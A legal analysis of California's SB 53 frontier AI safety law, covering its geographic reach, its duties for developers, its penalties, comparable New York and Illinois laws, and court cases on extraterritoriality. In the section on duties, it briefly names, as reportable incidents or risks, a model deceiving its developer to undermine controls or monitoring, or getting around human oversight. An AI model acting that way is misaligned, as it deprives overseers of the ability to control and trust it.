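The count of operations also doesn't depend on where the computing happens. It includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning by the developer. If the imaginary developer pre-trains a model in Texas and Ohio and finishes it in Indiana, all the computation counts toward one total, even though none of it happens in California.

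The count is less clear when one company modifies another's model. Suppose a San Francisco start-up fine-tunes a model that a Chinese company pre-trained with more than 10^26 operations. The start-up might be a frontier developer if the Chinese company's computation counts towards its total, but not if only its own does. Business groups complained that the bill did not deal properly with such "downstream" developers, but the final text did not add the clarification they wanted. The definition does not cover a company that only uses or resells someone else's model, because that company has not trained anything. Even so, the National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026) advises companies that deploy frontier models to check whether they are covered.

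### Why "initiated the training" matters

The word "initiated" may be about timing. A developer that started a training run last week has not yet trained a frontier model, and the run may still be far below 10^26 operations, so SB 53 also counts the computing power that the developer "intends to use". *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes a frontier developer as someone who has trained, or plans to train, a frontier model. That supports the timing reading but is broader than the statute, which covers a developer only once it has started training.

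The word "initiated" may also concern responsibility, since a company can initiate a training run by ordering it and leaving others to carry it out. Stability AI avoided direct liability in London for the first versions of Stable Diffusion partly because university researchers had trained them. A company that commissioned a training run would find that argument harder to make under SB 53. Merely supplying the chips probably doesn't count as initiating training, so Oracle would not become a frontier developer by renting a cluster to OpenAI.

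On either reading, the imaginary developer has initiated its training in California. Its executives approve the run in San Francisco, an engineer there enters a command, and software in Texas starts the job on thousands of chips. The developer could say that training began in Texas because it used no chips in California. The state could answer that giving the order initiates a run, much as someone in San Francisco who phones a Texas broker to sell shares has acted in San Francisco. If a court agreed, the presumption against extraterritoriality would not prevent the law from applying.

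Even if the court disagreed, the developer might still have to comply. The definition only identifies who has duties under the act, and most of those duties concern publishing, reporting and the treatment of employees. Similarly, a state could require every doctor who qualified abroad to display her diploma in her clinic without regulating foreign medical schools. A developer that relied on its Texas cluster would have to argue that California cannot consider events in Texas even when deciding who must file a report in Sacramento, which is a weak argument for a company headquartered in San Francisco.

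The word "initiated" matters more when the order to train comes from outside the state. If researchers at a foreign subsidiary choose and start a training run, the California parent can argue that it neither trained the model nor initiated the training. The affiliate definition counts the subsidiary's revenue, and the later discussion of Google DeepMind covers whether it does more than that. Moving the headquarters after training would not change the developer's status, because the definition covers anyone who "has trained" a frontier model and sets no end date.

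### The six duties

The table assumes that the imaginary developer has enough revenue to count as large.

| Duty | Who has it | What triggers it | Where that happens for the imaginary developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a safety framework | Large frontier developers | Being a large frontier developer | San Francisco, though parts of the framework concern machines in Texas |
| Publish a transparency report | All frontier developers, with more detail from large ones | Deploying a new or substantially modified frontier model | San Francisco, where executives approve the release, and wherever customers are |
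| Send the state summaries of risk from internal use | Large frontier developers | Assessing that risk | San Francisco and London, where staff use the model, and Texas, where it runs |
| Report critical safety incidents | All frontier developers | Discovering an incident | Wherever staff notice it |
| Avoid false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | All frontier developers; large ones also about their frameworks | Making a statement | Usually San Francisco |
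| Protect employees who report dangers | All frontier developers | Silencing or punishing a covered employee | Wherever managers decide and the employee works |

The duty to write and publish the framework clearly covers conduct in San Francisco. The framework must describe how the developer handles ten subjects, including the security of unreleased weights and the risk that a model used internally will get around human oversight. The developer must also comply with the framework, which can involve conduct elsewhere. If the developer promises in it that only fifty named employees can copy a model's weights, and a manager at the Texas site lets someone else do it, California could seek a penalty for a security failure in Texas. The developer would object that California was regulating a Texas building, but the duty to comply probably applies because the developer chose to make the promise,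 published it from California, and had executives there who were responsible for keeping it.

The transparency report is due by the time the model is deployed, and a model that never leaves the company doesn't need one. The report must give basic facts such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses, and a large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk. The third party who receives the model could be anywhere. If the imaginary developer licensed a model only to a bank in Tokyo, the text would still require a report, and the decision to release the model would connect the duty to California.

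SB 53 also covers such unreleased models by requiring a large developer to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it makes of whether its own use of a model could lead to catastrophe. The developer must send these summaries every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The text would apply even if the London researchers were the only people using the model and it ran on chips in Texas. A weakness is that the developer has to summarise only the assessments it makes. Its duty to make them comes indirectly from the framework, which must describe how it assesses and manages the risks of internal use.

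Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them. Three of the four types of incident involve actual harm, such as a death caused by the theft of a model's weights. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to undermine controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. Because discovery triggers the duty to report, a developer in San Francisco would have to report harm that occurred in Peru. If people are in imminent danger, the developer must tell an appropriate authority "with jurisdiction" within 24 hours. That authority could be the police in Texas or the FBI.

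The ban on false statements is the easiest part of the law to apply to a developer in San Francisco, because the developer normally issues its statements there. The ban does not cover good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances. Kumayama, Levi and colleagues point out in *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* that the same published statements can also fall under California's general false advertising law.

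The reach of the duty to protect employees is the hardest to predict. It covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The developer may not stop them from telling the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a serious danger or a violation of SB 53, or punish them for doing so. Baker Botts' *California's New Regulations for Developers of Frontier AI Models* says contractors have the same protection, but the Assembly committee notes that a late amendment removed them.

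Developers must notify covered employees of their rights, and can do so by posting a notice in "any workplace" they maintain and sending an equivalent to remote staff. Read literally, "any workplace" includes the site in Texas. If managers in San Francisco dismiss a security engineer who lives and works in Texas after she warns California's Attorney General about a model, she has a good argument because the decision was made in California. Her claim is still uncertain, because California courts have often looked at where an employee works, as the next section explains. A researcher employed by the London subsidiary would have a weaker argument, because his employer is a separate company that might not itself be a frontier developer.

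### How lawyers have filled the gap

For a developer based outside California, the lack of a territorial clause matters much more. Taken literally, SB 53 would require a laboratory in Hangzhou to file reports with California even if it had never employed or served anyone there. Courts are unlikely to accept that, so the law must have some limit that its text does not state. Lawyers and companies have described the law's scope differently.

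Alston & Bird's *California Focuses on Large AI Models* describes the law as covering developers of models "made available to users in California". That would be a sensible limit for the transparency report, but it does not fit the rest of the act. The act separately requires large developers to report on models they use only internally, and that duty would never apply if the law covered only models available to Californians. The article, a summary of the new law for clients, does not cite any provision for the limit.

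The California Legislature had already used such a limit in an earlier law, which the official summary at the start of SB 53 describes. That law requires developers to publish information about training data when they make a system "publicly available to Californians for use". SB 53 has no equivalent phrase. When a legislature includes a condition in one statute and omits it from another, courts often infer that the omission was deliberate. But omitting this one territorial condition doesn't show that the Legislature wanted no territorial limit at all.

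Morrison Foerster (2025) addresses its advice to companies that do business in California and develop foundation models. This reading fits the text better because it concerns the company rather than each model. Under it, a developer that sold one model in California would also have duties for its unreleased models. Baker Botts notes that the law is not explicitly limited to developers based in California. It similarly expects the state to apply the law to companies that sell AI products there, as California does with other laws for businesses that have sufficient contacts with the state.

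Anthropic has said that SB 53 makes transparency practices mandatory for "those building the most powerful AI systems in California". Anthropic is based in California, so it had little reason to word this with out-of-state developers in mind. The law firm Goodwin describes whom the law covers only in terms of computing power and revenue. That is faithful to the text, but it doesn't settle whether the law covers developers outside the state.

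*California Dreaming*, by the Singapore law firm TSMP, compares SB 53 with SB 243, a California law on companion chatbots, and says that SB 243 polices the storefront while SB 53 regulates "the factory floor". The comparison captures the duties that apply before a model goes on sale. It could also mislead, because the computing clusters used for training are mostly in other states and SB 53 has no rules for their operators. SB 1047, the broader bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required those operators to check whether customers intended to train a covered model. SB 53 dropped that requirement, along with one for safety protocols before training. These changes make it easier to defend the law as a set of reporting rules for developers.

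The legislative history does little to settle whether SB 53 applies to developers outside California. The Assembly committee's 29-page analysis does not discuss the bill's territorial reach, though it lists R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, among its examples of modern frontier models. Business groups also mentioned DeepSeek when they complained that the bill's focus on large developers would leave out small companies with powerful models, but they did not suggest that DeepSeek's location would put it beyond the bill's reach. These passages suggest that people involved with the bill were thinking about foreign developers, but they fall well short of showing the unequivocal intent that would overcome the presumption against extraterritoriality.

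When Governor Newsom signed the bill, he spoke of California's role in shaping AI policies "beyond our borders", according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. In context, he was offering the law as a blueprint for other governments, not claiming that it already bound companies elsewhere. The act's purpose is better evidence of a wide reach. The legislature said it wanted to alert the public to serious risks from the most advanced systems, and a model that helps someone make a biological weapon could harm Californians wherever its developer trained it. A court could reasonably infer from this that the law covers outside developers with substantial business in California.

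If a developer with its headquarters and all its AI staff in Seattle sells a frontier model to Californians, a transparency report for that model is much like other information that a state can require from sellers. Requiring a summary of how the developer's staff use a different, unreleased model internally is harder to justify. California would have to argue that the company's business there and the danger to residents give the state enough of an interest. Its case would be stronger if the unreleased model were an early version of a product that Californians would soon use.

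### Penalties and the clauses at the end

The Attorney General can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million for each violation, depending on its severity. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million. The penalties apply only to large frontier developers that fail to publish or send a required document, make a prohibited false statement, fail to report an incident or fail to follow their own frameworks. Since a large developer has annual revenue above $500 million, one violation costs it less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. The act doesn't specify how to count violations. If each missed quarterly summary counts as one violation, missing all four in a year could cost a developer up to $4 million.

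A smaller frontier developer must publish transparency reports and report incidents, but the act sets no civil penalty for failing to do so. Its employees can still sue it for retaliation, as the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) notes, and can seek a court order while the case continues. SB 53's duties also do not limit remedies under existing law, so the Attorney General could try the Unfair Competition Law, which can turn a violation of another statute into a separate claim.

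The penalty provision does not include orders to stop a training run or withdraw a model. That makes SB 53 easier to enforce against a company with an office and bank account in California, because the state needs only a court judgment and assets to collect from. Collecting from a company with no assets in the United States would be much harder, because courts in most countries refuse to enforce another government's penalties.

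Several clauses at the end of the law affect its reach. One of them, the severability clause, keeps the rest of the law in force if a court finds one provision "or its application" invalid. A court could therefore bar California from demanding internal-use summaries from the Seattle developer but leave the same duty in place for OpenAI. Without this clause, a successful challenge by an out-of-state developer would put the whole law at greater risk.

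Another clause requires courts to construe the act liberally to achieve its purposes. The state would cite it to support a broad reading of "initiated" or "deploy". The clause probably doesn't overcome the presumption against extraterritoriality by itself, because it doesn't specify where the law applies.

SB 53 also does not apply to the extent that federal law preempts it, which would be true even if the act did not say so. More unusually, it does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer. If a defence contract prohibited the imaginary developer from disclosing anything about a classified model, the developer would not have to send California a summary of that model's risks. The Office of Emergency Services can also let developers meet the incident-reporting duty by following a federal rule that is at least as strict, even if that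 rule does not require them to report to California. President Trump's order to challenge state AI laws does not by itself preempt SB 53, so a federal challenge would still have to succeed in court.

### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, addresses location directly. The bill its legislature passed in June 2025 applied only to frontier models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York. Gluck (2025) compared that version with California's law in *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act* and noted that both seek to regulate the developers of large frontier models. New York has since amended the act to bring it closer to SB 53. The amended act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and appears to keep the wording about location.

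This wording both extends and limits the law. A developer in San Francisco whose model has users in Brooklyn has deployed it partly in New York, so a court has less need to guess what the legislature wanted. The clause may also apply if a few engineers in a Manhattan office helped develop the model. But a model that a company builds, runs and uses entirely elsewhere is outside the act. If California had adopted the same clause, the imaginary developer would still be covered, because people in San Francisco develop its models. The Seattle developer would have a good defence for the unreleased model it used only in its own offices.

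*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, places Illinois's SB 315 in the same group of state measures. Territorial wording matters even more for SB 315 than for California's law, because none of the leading developers has its headquarters in Illinois. The state could rarely argue that someone had initiated a training run there, and would usually have to rely on users or business in Illinois. In 2005, the Illinois Supreme Court held that the state's consumer fraud statute, which did not clearly apply outside the state, covered a transaction only if its circumstances occurred primarily and substantially in Illinois. A similar test for an AI law would leave much of a developer's internal activity out of reach.

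### Compliance by developers outside California

Developers based in California have treated SB 53 as binding. On December 19, 2025, Anthropic became the first major developer to explain how it would comply, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). It separated its SB 53 compliance document from its voluntary safety policy, which can go further. In May 2026, OpenAI published a framework that maps its practices to SB 53 and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, according to Aesop Academy (2026).

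The best evidence that SB 53 reaches beyond California comes from Microsoft, which is based in Redmond, Washington. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) says that the company checks for early signs of dangerous abilities in any model covered by "applicable laws", and names SB 53, the EU's AI Act and the RAISE Act as examples. The checks take place during and after pre-training, after later training and before deployment. Microsoft appears to accept that SB 53 can apply to its models, but it doesn't say whether this is because of its sales in California, its offices there or something else. It had also voluntarily committed in May 2024 to publishing a framework, so complying may have been easier than arguing about jurisdiction.

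Because of those earlier commitments, other published frameworks are poor evidence that companies feel bound by California law. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, lists twelve companies that had published safety policies before SB 53 took effect, including Cohere in Canada, Naver in South Korea and G42 in the United Arab Emirates. Amazon, based in Seattle, published its framework in February 2025, seven months before Newsom signed SB 53, and tied it to the same international commitments.

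Mistral, France's leading developer, is not on METR's list, and neither is any Chinese company. These companies may not meet the law's thresholds, so their absence does not show that they are defying California. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that DeepSeek's latest models at the time were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. Mistral's 2025 revenue was probably too low to make it a large frontier developer, and if so, it would not need a framework even if it had trained a frontier model. Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report* scores the company zero for disclosing how it acquires training data, but SB 53 does not require that information.

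Estimates of how many companies the law covers are also uncertain. Brookings puts the number at about five to eight, including Microsoft, but also says that no current model comes near the threshold. The two statements are hard to reconcile, and the second looks wrong because a site like Abilene could pass 10^26 operations in less than two days. Baker Botts cites a projection of about 30 models above the threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. If that is roughly right, more foreign developers will soon have to decide whether the law applies to them. Alibaba, for example, has revenue far above $500 million and offers models to users around the world, so only its computing total and its location could keep it out of the group of large frontier developers.

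Outsiders can check whether a company has published a framework, but not whether it sends the confidential summaries of internal use. The Office of Emergency Services must publish annual reports on critical safety incidents from January 1, 2027, but these will combine and anonymise the information, so they might not reveal whether any developer outside California has filed a report.

No court appears to have imposed a penalty under SB 53 or ruled on its geographic reach. A court might not need to settle that question in a case against a San Francisco company, because much of the relevant conduct would have taken place in the state. The question would be harder if California penalized a developer such as Microsoft for failing to report on a model that it had trained and used only outside the state.

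## Three court cases on California businesses and residents acting outside the state

A company with its headquarters in California can argue that the state's law does not govern what it does elsewhere. Courts have considered versions of that argument in cases about overtime pay, art sales and medical waste. The California Supreme Court decided the overtime case, which concerned what a statute covers. A federal appeals court decided the other two, which concerned the U.S. Constitution. None involved AI, and no court appears to have applied them to an AI developer, so any conclusion about what they mean for training and safety testing is an inference.

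### Oracle's travelling instructors

Donald Sullivan and Deanna Evich lived in Colorado, and Richard Burkow lived in Arizona. All three taught customers of the software company Oracle to use its products. They worked mainly in their home states, but between 2001 and 2004 Sullivan also worked 74 days in California, Evich 110 and Burkow 20. Oracle, which then had its headquarters in Redwood Shores, California, paid them no overtime because it had classified them as teachers, who were exempt from the overtime laws.

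In *Sullivan v. Oracle Corp* (2011), the California Supreme Court first considered whether the state's overtime law protected three Oracle employees from Colorado and Arizona during full days and weeks of work in California. Oracle argued that the laws of their home states should apply instead. The court unanimously disagreed. The statute covers "any work" beyond eight hours in a day, and an exception for visitors would have encouraged employers to bring in cheaper workers from other states. Colorado required overtime only after 12 hours in a day or 40 in a week, and Arizona had no overtime law, but neither state had claimed an interest in regulating work done in California.

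The instructors also wanted overtime for their work in other states. Federal law entitled them to it, but they had missed the two- or three-year deadline for suing. They sued instead under California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL), which gave them four years to sue over the same violation. Oracle had decided mainly at its California headquarters to classify them as exempt from overtime, and this was the one agreed fact that connected the claim with California.

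The court held that this was not enough. Nothing in the UCL's wording or history overcame the presumption against extraterritoriality, so the instructors had to show an unlawful act in California. Adopting a mistaken classification policy "is not unlawful in the abstract", because federal law requires employers to pay overtime only when it is due, and a misclassified employee who never works more than 40 hours a week is owed none.

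The court left open whether the UCL might have applied if Oracle had paid the instructors from California, since underpaying someone is unlawful, but the agreed facts did not include where it paid them. The UCL Practitioner's *More on Sullivan v. Oracle Corp* (2011), a lawyer's commentary, concluded that the decision did not narrow the accepted view of the UCL's geographic reach. That is a fair reading, because the California Supreme Court confirmed that the UCL covers any unlawful business practice committed in California.

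The court had relied on the same presumption in 1916, when it refused compensation to a fisherman hired by a California company and injured in Alaska. It found nothing in the state's compensation law that showed an intention to cover injuries elsewhere. The law now expressly covers workers hired in California and injured outside it.

### Misleading investors from San Jose

Diamond Multimedia, a maker of graphics hardware and modems, had its headquarters in San Jose. Its share price doubled to more than $40 during 1995, and the company raised over $94 million by selling new shares that November. In June 1996 it disclosed that it would make a loss, and the price fell to about $9. Investors from across the country sued, alleging that executives had inflated the price with false statements while selling their own shares.

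*Diamond Multimedia Systems, Inc. v. Superior Court (Pass)* (1999) concerned a California law that made it unlawful for anyone "in this state" to make false statements to induce others to trade a company's shares. Diamond argued that the law protected only people who had traded in California. The California Supreme Court disagreed, five votes to two. The majority read "in this state" as describing where the manipulation had to happen, and another section let "any other person" who traded at the affected price sue for damages. The presumption against extraterritoriality did not apply, because the conduct that created the liability took place in California. The majority compared the investors to people injured in other states by defective products made in California, who can sue the manufacturer under California law.

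The majority also rejected a challenge under the dormant Commerce Clause because the statute regulated manipulation in California, not share trades elsewhere. California had its own interest in punishing such fraud, since its companies depend on money from investors in other states.

Justice Janice Rogers Brown dissented, quoting a letter in which the statute's principal drafter had acknowledged that "California cannot rule the United States". She also noted that voters had rejected, by three to one, a 1996 ballot measure containing a nearly identical provision without the words "in this state". Congress moved most class actions of this kind into federal court and overrode the state laws they relied on, but too late to affect the Diamond case. A federal statute can therefore override a state law that passes every territorial test.

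The two decisions are consistent because the laws involved are broken at different points. An executive in San Jose breaks the law when she makes the false statement, even if nobody buys a share. A company breaks the overtime law only when it fails to pay someone, so an executive in Redwood Shores who adopts a mistaken pay policy has not yet broken it. In the Oracle case, the court used the same distinction to explain why two earlier consumer cases, against Apple and the telephone company GTE, did not apply. In those cases, the deception itself had occurred in California.

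### Art sold in New York

California's Resale Royalty Act of 1976 entitled artists to 5% of the price when someone resold their work for at least $1,000. The act applied if the sale took place in California or if the seller lived there. An auction house that sold the work for its owner had to withhold the royalty, find the artist and pay them. The painter Chuck Close and several others sued Christie's, Sotheby's and eBay over unpaid royalties, including royalties on sales outside California by owners who lived in the state.

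An enlarged panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California and other western states, heard the case as *Sam Francis Foundation v. Christies, Inc* (2015). The majority gave the example of a Californian with a part-time apartment in New York who buys a sculpture there from a North Dakota artist and later sells it to a friend in New York. She would owe the artist a royalty even if the artist, the friend and the sculpture had never been to California.

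The majority "easily" concluded that the dormant Commerce Clause forbids applying the act to sales outside California. It relied on *Healy v. Beer Institute* (1989), a U.S. Supreme Court decision on alcohol prices, which held that a state cannot apply a statute to commerce wholly outside its borders, even if that commerce has effects inside the state. The majority struck out the clause about sellers who live in California and kept the one about sales in California. The act, like SB 53, had a severability clause. Before the act passed, the legislature's own lawyers had warned that applying it to sales elsewhere would be unconstitutional.

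Judge Stephen Reinhardt agreed that California could not impose duties on New York auction houses for sales in New York, but he thought the state could require its own residents to hand over part of what they earned from such sales. He reasoned that, as applied to residents, the act did not regulate the sale, because it set no price or terms and took effect only after the sale was complete. Judge Marsha Berzon was unsure whether he was right and would have left the question open, because no California seller was a party to the case. The majority replied that the constitutional rule was the same for sellers and agents.

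In its *Sam Francis v. Christies Cert Petition* (2015), the Sam Francis Foundation asked the U.S. Supreme Court whether a state law could be invalid solely because it regulated commerce outside the state, even if it neither discriminated against interstate commerce nor burdened it excessively. The Court did not address that question until 2023, in a case about pork. That decision may have weakened the Ninth Circuit's approach.

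### Medical waste treated in Kentucky and Indiana

Daniels Sharpsmart, an Illinois company, collects used needles and other medical waste. It had a treatment and transfer plant in Fresno, and to get a permit it had agreed to comply with all applicable provisions of California's Medical Waste Management Act. The act generally requires incineration, but in 2014 no incinerator in California could take the company's waste, which contained traces of drugs and human tissue. For some time the company sent it to an incinerator in Baltimore.

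The company then switched to cheaper plants in Kentucky and Indiana that used other methods, which those states allowed. Between September and December 2014, it sent them about 320,000 pounds of waste. California's health department insisted that waste from California be incinerated wherever it went, and fined the company $618,000 for 618 violations. The company went back to incineration, at a much higher cost, and sued the officials responsible.

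In *Daniels Sharpsmart v. Smith* (2018), a Ninth Circuit panel unanimously upheld an order that barred California from enforcing its Medical Waste Management Act against Daniels Sharpsmart's disposal of waste in other states. The ruling was preliminary and found only that the company would probably win, but the three judges had little doubt about the merits. They wrote that "some nexus" with a state does not justify regulating transactions wholly outside it. Plants in Kentucky and Indiana had received and treated the waste, apparently lawfully, and nothing showed that this had any effect in California. If the state could regulate the waste after it left California, it could also regulate how people anywhere used or discarded any product that came from the state.

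The judges protected the officials from paying damages because earlier cases had not clearly established that applying this act outside the state was unconstitutional.

California has since lost a similar case over a law against deals in which a drug company pays a competitor to delay selling a cheaper version of the company's drug. In February 2025 a federal judge permanently barred the state from enforcing that law outside its borders. According to White & Case's *Dreamin' of entering a patent settlement agreement in California?*, the judge emphasised deals in which none of the parties, the agreement or the drug sales had any connection with California. It is therefore arguable whether the same reasoning would protect a company based in the state. California appealed, and Law360's *Association for Accessible Medicines v. Bonta* reports that in May 2026 the state told the Ninth Circuit that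 the ruling could endanger many long-standing state laws.

### A safety decision in San Francisco

Suppose the imaginary developer plans to pause a training run halfway through to test whether the model can help someone make a biological weapon. An executive in San Francisco cancels the test to save three weeks, and the run continues in Texas. Whether the developer has broken a California statute depends on whether the statute forbids canceling the test or continuing the run without it.

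If the statute forbids a developer to approve further training without the test, the unlawful act is the approval, which the executive gave in San Francisco. The case would then resemble Diamond's, and the presumption against extraterritoriality should not apply. If the statute instead forbids running a training job on an untested model, the executive's decision looks more like Oracle's pay policy, because the forbidden event happens on chips in Texas. The state could answer that Oracle's instructors worked in person in other states, while engineers in San Francisco run the training job remotely.

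If a statute requires a developer to send test results to Sacramento, the violation is the failure to send them. The California Supreme Court suggested that the place of payment might matter when an employer fails to pay wages. By the same logic, a failure to report would occur where the developer should have prepared and sent the report, most likely at its headquarters.

SB 53 does not require this particular test. But it does require a large developer to follow its published safety framework, so cancelling a test promised there could be a violation. The developer might argue that the failure occurred in Texas or London, where staff would have run the test. The state could persuasively answer that the duty belongs to the company, whose headquarters decided not to perform it. The decision to cancel a promised test is itself a large part of the violation, unlike Oracle's decision, which became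 unlawful only when the company failed to pay someone.

The same reasoning helps the security engineer in Texas whose managers in San Francisco dismiss her for warning California's Attorney General about a model. *Sullivan* need not defeat her claim, even though she works outside California, because the court there was dealing with overtime, which depends on hours of work in a particular place. SB 53 forbids retaliation, and her managers arguably retaliated in San Francisco, when they decided to dismiss her and sent the notice. The developer would reply that she lost her job in Texas, and that Texas has the greater interest in how employers treat people who work there. Her claim would be stronger if she had been in San Francisco for a month when she was dismissed.

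Companies can avoid a rule that covers decisions made in California by making those decisions elsewhere. After the ruling on drug settlements, FBT Gibbons' *California's ban on reverse payment settlements* advised manufacturers not to negotiate, sign or complete such settlements in California. An AI developer's board could likewise fly to Nevada to approve a training run. If the rule also covered daily supervision of the run, the trip would do little to avoid it unless the engineers moved out of California too.

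### A false statement published from California

Suppose the developer publishes a report saying that it tested the model and found no danger, when it never ran the test. The model is in Texas and the staff who should have tested it are in London, but an employee in San Francisco wrote the report and posted it online. California's case is much easier here. Under the securities law in the Diamond case, a statement was made "in this state" if someone in California made it or deliberately spread it there. SB 53's ban on false statements about catastrophic risk doesn't contain the phrase "in this state", but a court could decide where a statement was made in the same way.

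California can punish a lie told in San Francisco about a cluster in Texas, because it would be punishing the lie and not regulating the cluster. The victims can also be anywhere, at least if the statute allows it. The investors could sue from other states because the securities law gave a remedy to any person who had traded at the affected price. The Attorney General can also use the Unfair Competition Law (UCL) against fraudulent business practices, as he has in a lawsuit against OpenAI over its testing.

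The developer would have a better defence if London staff had written and published the report without involving anyone in San Francisco. California would then have to base its case on the developer deliberately circulating the report in the state, for example by sending it to customers there.

A ban on false statements does not by itself require a developer to run a test. The developer could cancel the test and not mention it. But if another rule requires it to publish what it tested, as SB 53 does to some extent, it has to admit the omission or lie about it. California can therefore put pressure on a developer's conduct in Texas without directly regulating anything there.

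### A rule on training itself

Suppose California required every developer headquartered in the state to pause its training runs every two weeks, wherever the chips were, and test the model for dangerous abilities. The presumption against extraterritoriality would not help a developer challenging the law, because the legislature would have made clear that the law applied outside the state, so the developer would have to rely on the Constitution.

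A developer challenging California's authority would start with the art case, in which the Ninth Circuit held that a seller's residence in California did not entitle the state to regulate a sale in New York. The developer would compare its headquarters to the seller's home. The medical waste case would help it more. Daniels Sharpsmart had a plant and a permit in California, and the waste came from there, but the state still could not control the waste's treatment in Kentucky. Likewise, suppose a developer built an early version of a model in San Francisco and copied it to Texas for further training, where a cluster's owner supplied the chips and electricity under a lease that was lawful there. The developer could argue that the model's origin gave California no authority over what happened to it in Texas.

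Under *Healy*, judges must also consider what would happen if many or all states passed similar laws. If California can regulate training in Texas because the developer's headquarters are in San Francisco, then Washington State can regulate Microsoft's data centers across the country. States might also disagree about who was directing a training run. A developer with senior staff in both San Francisco and Seattle could have to pause for tests on Monday under one state's law and on Thursday under the other's, leaving thousands of chips idle each time.

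California could try to avoid these objections by forbidding executives in the state to order an untested run, so that the unlawful act took place in California. The developer would reply that under *Healy* courts look at a law's practical effect, and that both versions of the rule would stop the same run in Texas. If changing the wording were enough, California could have saved its art royalty by forbidding residents to decide to sell a sculpture in New York without paying the artist.

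The state's best answer is that a training run directed from San Francisco is not wholly outside California. In the sculpture example, the sale's only connection to the state was the seller's home address. The medical waste had left the state, and the judges saw no sign that treating it elsewhere affected anyone in California. A training run, however, depends throughout on people in San Francisco, who choose the data, watch the results and can stop the job at any time. Millions of Californians may also use the finished model. On this view, the testing rule regulates work that people do in California, much as the securities law regulated what executives said there, and the effects in Texas result from that.

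The state could also cite Reinhardt's dissent, which said that the dormant Commerce Clause is mainly concerned with protectionism. A testing rule for developers headquartered in California would burden local companies but not their competitors elsewhere. It also probably wouldn't force anyone to break another state's law. Texas does not require developers to train without testing, so a developer could obey both states by pausing the training run.

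Under current Ninth Circuit decisions, the developer probably has the better argument against a rule that applies only because the company is headquartered in California. The state's chances improve if the rule covers only runs that people in California direct, and improve further if it requires those people to assess or report risks without regulating how they operate the chips. It is hard to say by how much, because neither the art case nor the medical waste case involved anything like remote control of a machine from inside California.

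California's legal case would be much weaker if it imposed duties on the cluster's owner. If it required Oracle or Crusoe to cut off any tenant in Abilene that had missed a test, for example, those companies would be in the same position as Christie's and Sotheby's. Even Reinhardt agreed that California could not tell the auction houses what to do in New York.

California can sometimes regulate more conduct outside the state by attaching conditions to what people want to do in California. Its gambling law denies a cardroom licence to anyone who owns more than 1% of a business that offers casino-style gambling. Cardroom operators who lived in California argued that this regulated conduct outside the state, but the Ninth Circuit upheld the restriction in *Flynt v. Bonta* (2025). Daily Journal's *9th Circuit upholds California's cardroom ownership restrictions* (2025) reports that the judges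 treated the 2023 pork decision as a key precedent.

California does not license AI laboratories. If it did, it could try to refuse a licence to any company that trained models elsewhere without testing them. A developer would cite the medical waste case, in which a California permit did not let the state punish the permit holder for what it did in Kentucky and Indiana. The state would cite the cardroom case and argue that it was only deciding who could operate in California. If the state won, a developer that did not want to test its models could keep training them in Texas, but it would have to move its San Francisco laboratory.

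## Pork, training data and AI models: rules triggered by sale in California

A developer that moved its laboratory out of San Francisco would probably still want customers there. A California rule triggered by sale in the state would still apply to that developer, and it could cover how the developer made the product as well as the product itself. The leading case on such rules concerns the sale of pork in California.

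In November 2018, about 63% of California voters approved Proposition 12. It bans the sale of whole cuts of pork in California if the breeding pig they come from, or that pig's mother, had too little room to lie down, stand up, stretch its limbs or turn around. Some farms keep pregnant pigs for 16 weeks in metal crates about the size of the animal. California imports almost all its pork, so nearly all the farms affected were in other states, such as Iowa and North Carolina.

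Two farming groups challenged the law in court. They estimated that complying would raise farm costs by 9.2%, or about $13 a pig, and that firms outside California would initially pay most of this. They conceded that the law treated Californian and outside farmers alike. The lower courts dismissed the case without a trial, and the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the dismissal by five votes to four in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023).

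### Effects outside the state

The groups mainly argued that a state law is almost always invalid if its practical effect is to control commerce outside the state. They based this on three earlier decisions about the prices of milk, liquor and beer. The Ninth Circuit had relied on the beer decision, *Healy*, when it ruled against California in the art and medical waste cases.

All nine justices rejected the argument. Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing for the Court, explained that each of the three price laws had discriminated against outsiders. The Connecticut law in *Healy*, for example, made out-of-state beer suppliers promise that their prices in Connecticut were no higher than in neighbouring states, which gave local drinkers less reason to shop across the border. Gorsuch thought a general ban on state laws with effects elsewhere would threaten many ordinary laws, such as income taxes, which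 persuade some people to move away, and environmental rules, which affect where companies build factories.

The Court did leave in place a narrower limit on a state's power to regulate conduct in other states. In a footnote, Gorsuch discussed a 1982 case in which four justices found an Illinois law on company takeovers invalid because it directly regulated transactions in other states between people with no connection to Illinois. He did not endorse or reject that conclusion, but said that Proposition 12 was different because it covered only pork that companies chose to sell in California. He also noted that other parts of the Constitution, including due process, can limit a state's reach.

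### Burdens and benefits

The groups also argued that the law's burden on interstate commerce clearly exceeded its benefits to Californians. The five justices who ruled against them disagreed about why this argument failed.

| Justices | Can courts weigh economic costs against moral and health benefits? | Did the groups plausibly allege a substantial burden on interstate commerce? | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
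| Gorsuch, Thomas | No | No | Dismiss |
| Barrett | No | Yes | Dismiss |
| Sotomayor, Kagan | Yes | No | Dismiss |
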